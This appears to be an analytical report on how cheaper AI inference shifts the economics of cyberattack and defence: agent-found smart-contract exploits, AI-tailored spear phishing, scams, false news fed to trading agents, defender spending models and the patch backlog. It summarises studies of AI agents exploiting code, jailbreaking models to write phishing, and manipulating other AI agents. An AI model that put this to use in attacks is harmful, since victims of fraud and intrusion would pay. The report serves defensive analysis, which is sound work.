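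A couple of hours of skilled work per exploit would wipe out that profit, and so would competition from other people who find the same flaws. Four days after the agent found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer recovered the money from the other contract and returned it to its owners. If others got to half of such flaws first, an attacker's expected income would be about $1,850, against $3,476 in costs.

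However, Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole scan fell by the same proportion, to about $1,040, the scan would be profitable even for an attacker who lost half the races. The scan's cost may fall more slowly than that, since most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing.

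Income is also very uneven. In a separate test on contracts that thieves had already robbed, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money the agents could have taken. Many attackers could therefore lose money for a long time while a few do extremely well. Two flaws are also too few to estimate what a typical scan would earn.

Later studies disagree about how well agents handle real contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) reported the most discouraging results for attackers. It gave five agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The agents mostly read code without settling on a plan, or gave up after several failures. The best agent had scored 61% on the original benchmark, where the tasks were tidier. Still, no successes in 110 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and attacks could be profitable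 at that rate if the payoff were large.

*CyberChainBench* (2026), which appeared three months later, reports much better results on real flaws. DeepSeek V4 got an exploit score of 37% at $0.37 per case, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 42% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most, at $14.92, and scored only 20%. Newer models and differences in task setup may each explain part of the gap between the two studies. An attacker who picks a model carefully can pay a small fraction of the highest price without giving up much performance.

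### The price of solving a hacking challenge

Other kinds of hacking are cheap in the laboratory too. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of 39 challenges from hacking competitions, with a spending limit for each attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them at a reported $1.16 per solved challenge. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76% with a limit of $0.80 and 86% with a limit of $2.10.

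The true cost of a solution may be even lower. The reported figures seem to come from dividing the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. For example, 39 attempts with another DeepSeek model could have cost at most about $29 under its limit, but the listed total is $65. If the figures were calculated this way, each GPT-5.5 solution cost about 40 cents.

Some of the most capable models refused to take part. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. But DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none, and at its higher limit it cost only about 25% more per solution than GPT-5.5. So refusals by the leading closed models wouldn't have made this kind of work expensive.

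These figures are a poor guide to what a real break-in costs, partly because the researchers counted only the cost of tokens. The challenges also differ from real attacks: every challenge has a solution, nobody is watching for intruders, and solving one brings in no money. The results show that inference is now a small expense for well-defined hacking problems, so the cost of a real attack probably depends more on choosing targets, staying hidden and getting paid.

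### Phishing

The best evidence on phishing comes from a trial with 101 volunteers, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Some volunteers received generic spam, some emails written by human experts, and others emails that an AI tool had tailored after looking up each recipient online. Of those sent spam, 12% clicked on a link, compared with 54% in each of the other two groups. The AI tool's work cost about four cents per person, and doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes.

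The researchers then estimated what each method would earn. They assumed that a successful theft brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, a rate they borrowed from ordinary online marketing. They valued time at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. This gives the following figures per email:

| | Generic spam | Human expert | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected income | $0.37 | $1.73 | $1.72 |
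| Human time | $1.37 | $2.74 | $0.09 |
| Inference and sending | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Profit or loss | −$1.01 | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

AI makes tailored phishing profitable here because it replaces half an hour of work with about a minute. A further fall in token prices would make very little difference, since even free inference would raise the profit only from $1.58 to $1.62. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that a tailored email now costs between 0.2 and 0.4 cents to generate, so most of that 4-cent saving has probably already happened.

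Building the tool is a larger expense. The 2024 trial's estimate was $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time, and an attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to earn that back. Free inference would lower that number only to about 9,950, but if coding agents halved the cost of building the tool, it would fall to about 5,100. Cheaper and better agents could therefore help phishing attackers more by reducing the cost of building the tool than by reducing the cost of writing the emails.

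The biggest uncertainty is how many clicks lead to a theft. An attacker would need about 54,000 targets to break even at the lowest rate the researchers considered, 0.6%, but fewer than 3,000 at the highest, 7.9%. The trial couldn't show which rate is right because nobody in it lost any money. The estimates also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into a theft, so the researchers acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high. They also expect profits to shrink as people and companies adapt.

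A later trial tested older people, whom fraudsters often target. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that AI-written emails deceived 11% of the 108 volunteers. That is well below the earlier trial's 54%, but the two trials used different volunteers and emails. An 11% success rate would still be high for an email that costs less than a cent to write.

### Scams that take weeks

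In a romance scam, the criminal builds a relationship with the victim over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, almost entirely by text. The other 13% ran the organisation, took the victims' money and laundered it.

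Gressel and colleagues also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one a human and the other an AI agent. The volunteers believed both were human. They trusted the agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The trial was small and covered only the trust-building stage, but it suggests that a language model could automate most of the labor in these scams.

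If every worker cost the same, automating 87% of the jobs would cut labour costs by at most a factor of about 7.7. The saving could well be smaller because the gangs pay forced workers very little, although they have to house and guard them.

The senior staff who take the money would then limit how many people the gang can rob. If they can handle 50 victims a month and cheap agents win the trust of 500, the gang can still rob only 50, but it can choose the richest. Until somebody automates this last stage too, cheap agents may increase the amount stolen per victim more than the number of victims.

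### Campaigns that need an audience

Unlike a phishing email, which needs only one reader, an influence campaign needs many, and producing text cheaply doesn't attract them. If 1,000 fake articles reach no more people than ten did, the campaign gains nothing from the other 990. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the 2024 phishing trial, where generic spam was quicker to produce than the experts' emails but lost just as much money because so few people clicked.

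AI might help a political campaign more by tailoring messages to small groups than by producing more of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that cheap generation weakens the trade-off between the volume and quality of deceptive messages, but the evidence for this comes mostly from fraud. Getting someone to click a link is much easier than changing their vote, and none of the trials above measured political opinions. The case that cheap inference makes political campaigns more worthwhile is therefore much weaker than the case for phishing.

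False stories can also target other people's software. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested simulated trading agents that read the news before they buy or sell. A false story costs less than a cent to write, and in tests on past market data it caused each agent to place about $16,000 in trades. The study estimates that someone who traded just ahead of the agents could make about $10 per agent. That's hardly worth the effort for one agent, but if 1,000 agents read the same feed, the same story would earn the trader about $10,000.

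The researchers measured only the trades, so the profit is an estimate. A real attacker would also need to get the story into a feed the agents read, have money to trade with, and avoid attention from market regulators. But the attack becomes more valuable as more people use trading agents, so if cheap inference makes these agents more popular, it will raise the attack's value as well as lower its cost.

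## How much defenders should spend when attackers' costs fall too

Cheaper language models also help defenders. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists defensive tasks they make cheaper, such as understanding code, reproducing flaws and drafting fixes. If attack and defence both get cheaper, a company could sensibly spend either more or less on security. Several economic models of this choice give different results, mainly because their assumptions about the attacker differ.

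### When the threat is fixed

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the usual starting point. A firm has information to protect, such as a customer list. It knows how likely an attack is, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much a breach would cost. Spending on security lowers the chance of success, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

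In one version of the model, the chance that an attack succeeds is

v ÷ (1 + αz)

where v is the chance without extra security, z is the amount spent, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose an attack on an unprotected firm always succeeds, the expected loss is $400,000, and α is 0.00001. The firm does best by spending $100,000, which halves its expected loss to $200,000.

That is 25% of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of that loss. They assumed that extra security has no fixed costs, and they left out catastrophic losses, so the limit doesn't apply to a power grid. In one of the two families, very exposed information isn't worth protecting, because even a modest improvement costs too much.

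The model can give a rough idea of what cheaper AI does. Suppose attacks become four times as likely (say, a 40% chance of a $4 million breach instead of 10%), or each dollar of defence buys four times as much protection, or both:

| | Best spending | Remaining expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Attacks four times as likely | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
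| Defence four times as effective | $75,000 | $100,000 | $175,000 |
| Both | $175,000 | $200,000 | $375,000 |

Better tools alone would let the firm cut its budget. If attacks also increase by the same factor, the firm should spend 75% more than it did at the start, and it still ends up worse off.

The main thing missing from this model is an attacker who responds. The chance of an attack is fixed, like the chance of a storm, whereas real attackers can try again after a failure or give up on a target that has become too difficult.

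### When the attacker can respond

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who chooses how many times to try. Each attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success. The attacker doesn't try at all if that chance is below roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the value of a break-in. They call the defensive spending needed to lower the chance that far the price of deterrence.

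In one example, a break-in is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker gives up if the chance of success per attempt is 9.5% or less. Suppose that chance starts at 50% and halves with every $10,000 the defender spends. The defender then has to spend about $24,000 to deter the attacker. If the cost of an attempt falls to $1,000, the defender has to get the chance down to about 1%, which costs about $57,000.

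Without protection, the defender in the cheaper-attack case would expect to lose almost the full $100,000, because the attacker would keep trying. Deterrence costs 57% of that expected loss, so it is worth buying even though the price is far above Gordon and Loeb's ceiling.

In this example, however, Ebel and Mitra found that a defender does best by spending nothing if each attempt initially has more than about an 80% chance of breaching its systems. Partial protection isn't worth buying, partly because it can provoke the attacker into trying harder. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the cut-off falls to about 66% under the same formulas. Cheaper attacks therefore raise the best budget for moderately exposed defenders and reduce it to zero for some of the most exposed.

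In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender can pay to find flaws before the attacker does or to throw intruders out faster after a break-in. Both reduce the attacker's expected gain. Deterrence requires the speed of discovery multiplied by the speed of repair to reach a threshold that doubles whenever the attacker's costs halve.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. When a unit of attack effort costs 4 or more, existing defences are enough to deter the attacker. Between 0.6 and 4, the defender should pay for deterrence. Below 0.6, deterrence costs more than it saves, so the defender should accept some break-ins and try to keep them short. At a cost of 0.125, it should spend only on faster repair. An intruder still gets in about 73% of the time, but the defender's total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could pay only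 for finding flaws.

This advice depends on the damage growing steadily for as long as the intruder has access. That may be true when someone quietly uses a company's computers, but it's much less true when an agent copies the whole customer database in its first few minutes. Faster agents will make that second kind of break-in more common, and preventing it is worth more than the model suggests.

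### How attackers' AI weakens defences

In the models so far, the attacker's spending buys more attempts or a faster search. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds that attackers use AI to get around whatever defences they find. For example, if a company buys a good detector of fraudulent emails, attackers can test their emails against similar detectors until one gets through.

Bono uses a contest model, in which rivals' spending sets each one's chance of winning. The probability of a breach is

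q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, and h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack. The amount of AI the defender deploys is d, the effectiveness of each unit is δ, and s is the breadth of the signals, such as logs and alerts, that this AI can use.

Suppose the breach probability starts at 20%. The attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, raising h from 1 to 2 and the probability to 33%. The defender deploys two units of AI, with δ and s both equal to 1, lowering the probability to 14%. The attacker then learns to evade half of this defence, which reduces δ to 0.5 and brings the probability back to 20%.

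The attacker therefore gains from both stronger attacks and weaker defences. Bono calls the defences' loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. It matters only if the defender has deployed defences, since otherwise the attacker has nothing to evade.

To compare the two sides, Bono divides the effect of a little more attacking AI by the effect of a little more defensive AI:

R = h′(1 + δds) ÷ (hδs) + |δ′|d ÷ δ

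The terms h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests more. In the last step of the example, h is 2 and δ is 0.5. Suppose further investment by the attacker raises h at a rate of 0.5 per unit and lowers δ at a rate of 0.25 per unit. With no defensive AI, R would be 0.5, so a unit of attack would have half the effect of a unit of defence. With the defender's two units in place, R is 2, so the defender's investment has made the attacker's next unit more valuable.

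This doesn't mean the defender should have spent less. R compares units of AI, which may cost the two sides very different amounts, and it doesn't measure how much each side has at stake.

Bono looks for an equilibrium, a pair of spending levels at which neither side would gain by changing its own. Attackers stop investing in AI fairly soon if they can evade defences only slightly, but both sides keep spending heavily if evasion is easy. Bono also sets out conditions under which there is at most one equilibrium with both sides investing. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it assumes an attacker who anticipates the defender's reply, whereas in this type of equilibrium each side takes the other's spending as given.

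A more useful formula avoids this problem, because it needs only the defender's best response. Bono defines the attacker's leverage as h ÷ δ, which combines the two gains. When the defender spends the best amount for itself, the breach probability is

√[(q₀ × cost per unit of defence × leverage) ÷ ((1 − q₀) × loss × s)]

In the table below, the baseline probability is 20%, a breach costs 100 and s is 1. Leverage of 4 means h is 2 and δ is 0.5, and leverage of 16 means h is 4 and δ is 0.25.

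| Attacker's leverage | Cost per unit of defence | Breach probability | Best spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 7 |
| 16 | 1 | 20% | 12 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 10% | 8 |

When the attacker's leverage quadruples, the defender should spend 12 instead of 7. The breach probability still doubles, from 10% to 20%, because getting it back to 10% would cost more than it would save. If defensive AI then becomes four times cheaper, the probability returns to 10% and the best budget falls to 8, slightly more than at the start.

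The example holds leverage fixed within each row. In the full model, the attacker would also respond to cheaper defence, which could help or hurt the defender. Bono finds that as defences grow, attackers at first invest more, because there is more to evade, and later invest less, because the target is too hard.

Cheaper inference can leave security roughly unchanged if it lowers the cost of defence by as much as it raises attackers' leverage, but there is no strong reason to expect the two changes to match. Leverage depends on how well attackers can use the models, while defenders must also pay staff and wait for patches, and cheaper tokens barely affect either.

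### Why sharing information may matter more than spending

Attackers can enter a large organisation through many attack surfaces, such as email, staff laptops and cloud accounts. If a fixed team of analysts has to watch ten surfaces separately, each surface gets a tenth of the team's attention. In Bono's model, attackers' AI is then ten times as effective relative to defenders' AI as it would be with a single surface, at least before either side has invested.

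The organisation can avoid this by connecting what it learns across surfaces. A suspicious email to an accountant might mean little alone, but it could explain an odd login to the payroll system an hour later. If every signal from one surface were fully useful on all the others, the disadvantage of having ten surfaces would disappear. Even if signals were only a tenth as useful elsewhere, the disadvantage would shrink from a factor of ten to about five.

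This part of the argument is a mathematical result, but it assumes that attention is the bottleneck. If automated systems can watch each new surface as closely as the last, adding surfaces doesn't dilute the defence. The model shows that connecting signals can be very valuable, but Bono treats sharing them as free, so a company can't use the model to decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on connecting signals or on better detectors.

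Bono then conjectures that the idea extends to sharing between organisations. A bank that warned every other bank about a new kind of attack would bear the cost while the others got most of the benefit, so banks probably share too little. Bono also suggests that organisations spend too much on private defences, because these partly push attackers towards someone else. Neither claim comes from a formal model with many defenders.

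The claim about sharing too little seems quite safe, since it follows from the standard economics of public goods. The claim about overspending is less certain because it assumes that an attacker goes after only the best target. That fits a skilled gang with time for one victim a month, but a gang with a thousand cheap agents can attack every target that looks profitable. One company's better security then doesn't push attackers towards anyone else. If anything, cheap inference weakens the case that companies spend too much on protecting themselves.

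### Decoys that waste attackers' time

Defenders can also try to raise attackers' costs directly. A honeypot is a decoy computer that no one has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who connects to it is almost certainly an intruder. Intruders waste time and tokens exploring it, and reveal their methods as they do.

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, tried to make convincing decoys cheaper to run. Their honeypot answers common commands with ordinary software and sends only the rest to a language model. It also stores answers for reuse and uses shorter prompts. These changes cut token use per session by 63%, from about 13,100 tokens in the team's initial version to about 4,900.

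The saving is small in absolute terms. At the November price of the cheapest small models from the leading companies, 4,900 output tokens cost about a quarter of a cent, and 13,100 cost less than a cent. How much the decoy costs the attacker matters more, but Cantelli-Forti and colleagues haven't measured that yet. They also planned for the decoy to remember returning intruders and show them the files they had left behind, but the tested version doesn't.

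Making decoys believable was difficult. One model passed about 97% of automatic plausibility checks on its own but only about 57% inside the honeypot. It tended to write out its reasoning ("The user wants to...") where an intruder would expect the output of a command. Filters and clearer instructions fixed this in a short test of 13 commands. Nobody has yet tested whether the decoy fools a person or an agent actively looking for one.

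Wasting an attacker's tokens also becomes less effective as tokens get cheaper. A decoy that wastes $5 of inference today would waste only 50 cents' worth after a tenfold price drop. Making attackers doubt what they steal may remain more effective, because if half of the customer records in a haul are fake, the haul is worth much less to the thieves whatever tokens cost. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues expect decoys to deter mass attackers who care little about any particular target, but not attackers who are determined to reach one target. A decoy can still delay these determined attackers and reveal what they are doing.

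### Budgets, insurance and access to models

The models are easier to compare with losses than with actual budgets. Ebel and Mitra cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach cost $4.24 million in 2021, and *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites one of $4.88 million for 2024. A company with a 5% chance of a $4.88 million breach in a year has an expected loss of $244,000, and Gordon and Loeb's ceiling would be about $90,000. A company that faces persistent attackers might reasonably spend more than that.

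None of these models estimates how real budgets have responded to cheaper AI. Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative, and Bono's paper contains no data. The models are useful for working out whether defenders should spend more or less, but they are weak evidence about how much spending should change.

Companies' own use of AI may be a more immediate reason to spend on security. Choi models a firm that gives more capable agents wider access to its data and systems, so that a break-in does more damage. If the potential damage per agent quadruples, the firm's optimal security spending per agent can triple. In some high-loss settings, the firm does better by using less AI as the AI improves. The effect disappears if the firm limits each agent to the access it needs, but Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary. The model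 leaves out attackers who respond, so it probably understates the problem.

Insurance can reduce the incentive to spend, because Bono's formula counts only the loss that the defender bears itself. Suppose the company in the first row of the earlier table buys insurance that covers three-quarters of any loss, with no conditions attached. Its best spending drops from 7 to 2, and the breach probability doubles to 20%. An insurer can prevent this by demanding certain precautions or charging careless customers more, if it can check what they do. If attackers' costs fall quickly, it also has to keep those demands up to date.

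Subsidised access to models has the opposite effect because it lowers the cost of defence. In the same table, cutting that cost to a quarter halves the breach probability. The subsidy would help a defender less if it lacks the staff to act on what the models find.

Early access to a model can help defenders more than a lower price. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding ways to break into software, only to the makers of critical software. That gave them time to strengthen their systems with a tool that attackers didn't have.

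Breunig also proposed a rule for budgets, based on a finding by Britain's AI safety institute that spending more tokens on Mythos produced better results. As Willison relays the argument, defenders must spend more tokens finding exploits than attackers will spend using them. The budget this requires is limited in Ebel and Mitra's model, where a rational attacker never spends more than about 37% of what a break-in is worth. To outspend one attacker who is after $100,000, a defender would need about $37,000. Popular software attracts many attackers, but its users can also share the cost of searching it for exploits.

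The programmer antirez objects that more computing can't make up for a weaker model. In one test, weak models failed to properly identify a subtle flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. They guessed at familiar kinds of mistake and occasionally found part of the problem, but didn't work out how its parts fitted together. If that is typical of difficult flaws, a defender with $10,000 and early access to the best model could be safer than one with $100,000 and last year's model.

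## Why finding flaws gets cheap faster than repairing them

Finding a flaw in a program makes users safer only once they are running a repaired version. Before that, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the program's maintainers, and write, test and release a fix, which every user then has to install. AI has made finding flaws very cheap, and it can draft much of the report and the fix. It has helped much less with the steps that depend on a maintainer's judgement or a company's maintenance schedule.

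### What it costs to find a flaw

Some of the clearest figures come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that searched real open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A repair took 45 minutes on average. (DARPA's announcement gives higher shares, 86% found and 68% repaired. These match the 63 challenges counted in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.)

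Each successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or fixing it, cost about $152. Computing for the final cost $359,000 in total, of which $82,000 went on language models, so free tokens would have cut the bill by less than a quarter. The teams all searched the same programs, so the total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, including 18 real ones that nobody had planted. The teams wrote 11 fixes for real flaws, all in Java programs, and none for the six real flaws in C programs.

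Newer models seem to find flaws for less. In one search, Anthropic ran its Mythos model a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts the cost at most at about $400 to $800 per finding. The run that found a much-publicised flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. None of these figures includes the time people spend checking what the model reports.

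### How many findings are real

In the year to November 2026, Anthropic's models produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Security firms working with Anthropic had checked about one in six of them and confirmed 94% of those, according to Anthropic (2026). Maintainers usually confirm a much smaller share. The last three rows of this table come from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices:

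| Search | Findings judged | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models on open-source software | 6,376 | 6,009 (94%) | Outside security firms |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 112 | 22 (20%) | Mozilla, Firefox's maker |
| Mythos on curl | 5 | 1 (20%) | curl's maintainers |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner on curl | 45 | 5 (11%) | curl's maintainers |
| A security firm's review of curl with OpenAI | 22 | 1 so far (5%) | curl's maintainers |

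The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or no attacker is likely to reach it, whereas maintainers want to know whether it endangers their users. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), by curl's lead developer, classes 36 of the scanner's 45 findings as ordinary bugs. In the Mythos scan, Stenberg found that three of the five supposed vulnerabilities were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. Experts have checked curl unusually thoroughly, so in a neglected program a higher share of findings would probably be vulnerabilities.

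Models also tend to overrate how serious a flaw is. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Maintainers can therefore expect the bugs that the best models report to be real but often not urgent.

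### Who pays for a cheap report

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that as searching gets cheaper, the scarce resource becomes the people who check and repair what the search finds. Its cost model, slightly simplified, is:

cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ confirmed flaws

The Firefox search produced 112 reports, which contained 22 vulnerabilities. Its actual cost isn't public, so suppose it was $10,000. Suppose also that checking each report took an hour and that fixing and reviewing each confirmed flaw took 20 hours, with labor at $150 an hour.

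| | Searching | Checking | Fixing and review | Cost per fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $10,000 | $16,800 | $66,000 | $4,218 |
| Search ten times cheaper | $1,000 | $16,800 | $66,000 | $3,809 |
| Search ten times cheaper, twice as many reports | $1,000 | $33,600 | $66,000 | $4,573 |

Making the search ten times cheaper lowers the cost of a fix by only 10%. If the saving comes from using a weaker model that produces twice as many reports to find the same 22 flaws, each fix costs more than before.

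The person running the search can stop paying once it is done, so they may not care how much work it takes to check and fix the flaws. The maintainers then do that work, often unpaid on evenings and weekends. To address this externality, the paper proposes that companies that depend on free software pay for checking and a draft fix as well as the search. It also suggests measuring success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

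The argument relies on a few published searches for flaws, mostly by rich organisations with good reasons to advertise their successes. It would also be weaker if AI did more of the checking. Mozilla has partly achieved this by connecting Mythos to its existing systems for testing programs, removing duplicate reports and tracking repairs, but few volunteer projects have similar systems. Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 bugs in one version of Firefox, and fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026.

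### Report floods and bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities. According to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, curl's bounty paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries over seven years. It also attracted a flood of worthless AI-written reports, and the project closed it at the start of February 2026.

Worthless reports soon stopped being a problem, but the total number of reports kept rising. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% were confirmed, at least as high a share as before AI tools. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Ending the payments may have deterred people who only wanted money, but the models improved over the same months, so it's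 hard to say how much ending them helped.

Better reports also mean more work, since each real flaw needs a fix, a test and a public advisory. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so its maintainers could rest. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency came up. Customers with paid support contracts kept their full service that month, but no new company signed up for one. Perhaps curl's users weren't worried, or each expected someone else to pay.

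Since late October, curl has handled less serious flaws in public so that more people can help, although Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. More than 90% of reports in recent years have been about these less serious flaws.

HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty has closed too, and CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes such closures to the backlog of reports. Google, by contrast, paid a record $17 million or more in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and later changed its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the most useful kinds of report. Google can afford staff to handle the reports, while volunteers mostly have to find ways to receive fewer.

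### From report to released fix

Writing fixes was not the main obstacle before the surge in reports. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites figures from Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software. Software makers fixed 96.9% of the flaws it reported within its 90-day deadline, including extensions. AI tools now often supply a draft fix with the report, though Stenberg finds that the draft usually needs more work.

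Anthropic's public record shows what happened when the number of reports went up. Openwall (2026) preserved the figures for May:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched a larger share over time, but the backlog still tripled. They cleared about three flaws a day over those five months. At that rate, the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. These figures probably overstate the problem, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic doesn't notice every patch.

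The data have other problems. Garrity noticed in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed only 202. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. But even by Anthropic's own account, people can't keep up, and its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

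According to the same update, a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. At the time, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average presumably covers only those 75, so the typical time will be longer. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used one of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

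Even an urgent fix takes time to test and release. On September 15, curl received a report of one of its worst flaws in years, found by Anthropic's scanner. The team confirmed it within hours but didn't release the fix until October 14. It shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, but no further, for fear of introducing new mistakes. AI might have saved days of searching, but most of the 29 days between report and release came after the team had confirmed the flaw.

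### How long users take to install a fix

The best-known figures on patch installation come from the telecoms company Verizon. They cover flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has catalogued as already used by attackers. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch such a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier.

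Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, measures the delay differently, by counting how many affected copies are still open each week after CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue. After 28 days, 35% were still open in 2025, compared with 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was only nine days. This probably differs from Verizon's 43 days because a company can patch most of its machines quickly and then take weeks to reach the last few.

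Abbasi blames the workload. Companies closed more of these flaws than ever in 2025, but the number of affected copies grew by 78%, to 527 million. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells vulnerability management tools, so it has an interest in the conclusion that manual patching has reached its limit. Help Net Security notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching, so companies were already falling behind before the extra patches began to arrive.

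Some users can't install a fix. A large American power company asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of curl on its Windows computers. He had to refuse because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

### The race between exploitation and installation

According to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026), the security firm Mandiant estimates that attackers start using a flaw an average of seven days before a patch exists.

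An average like this can mislead. Suppose attackers start using nine flaws ten days after each is patched, and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is minus seven days, but a company that patched within a week would have been safe from nine of the ten. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which are the vast majority. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* cites figures from the data company VulnCheck, which found confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025. Of the 884 flaws whose first known attack came that year, 29% were attacked on or before the day they were published. Fast patching could still have helped with most of the others.

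For these flaws, both clocks can start on the day the patch comes out:

days of exposure = days until installation − days until exploitation

(If installation comes first, the exposure is zero.)

Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack, and a company needs 40 days to install it. The company is exposed for 10 days. Now suppose AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days and the company's to 20. Both are faster, but the exposure rises to 17 days because the attackers saved 27 days and the company only 20. To keep its exposure at 10 days, the company would need to install the patch in 13.

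If both times had halved, exposure would have halved too. The company is exposed for longer here because exploitation became ten times faster and installation only twice as fast. But attackers can save at most three more days, while the company could still save 17. Faster installation can't prevent attacks that begin before the patch is released, so a company has to rely on detecting intruders in those cases.

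Mandiant's and Verizon's figures cover different flaws, and one is a mean while the other is a median, so subtracting Mandiant's from Verizon's doesn't show that companies are exposed for 50 days. Data on how exposure has changed for the same set of flaws would be much more useful than either figure.

There is some direct evidence that AI speeds up exploitation. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exploit several serious flaws within hours, using only the published descriptions and the programs' public change history. Publishing a fix therefore helps attackers who read it quickly, as well as the users who install it.

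### Why slow organisations may lose most

Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many trailing-edge organisations have escaped attack only because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time, and cheap agents weaken that protection.

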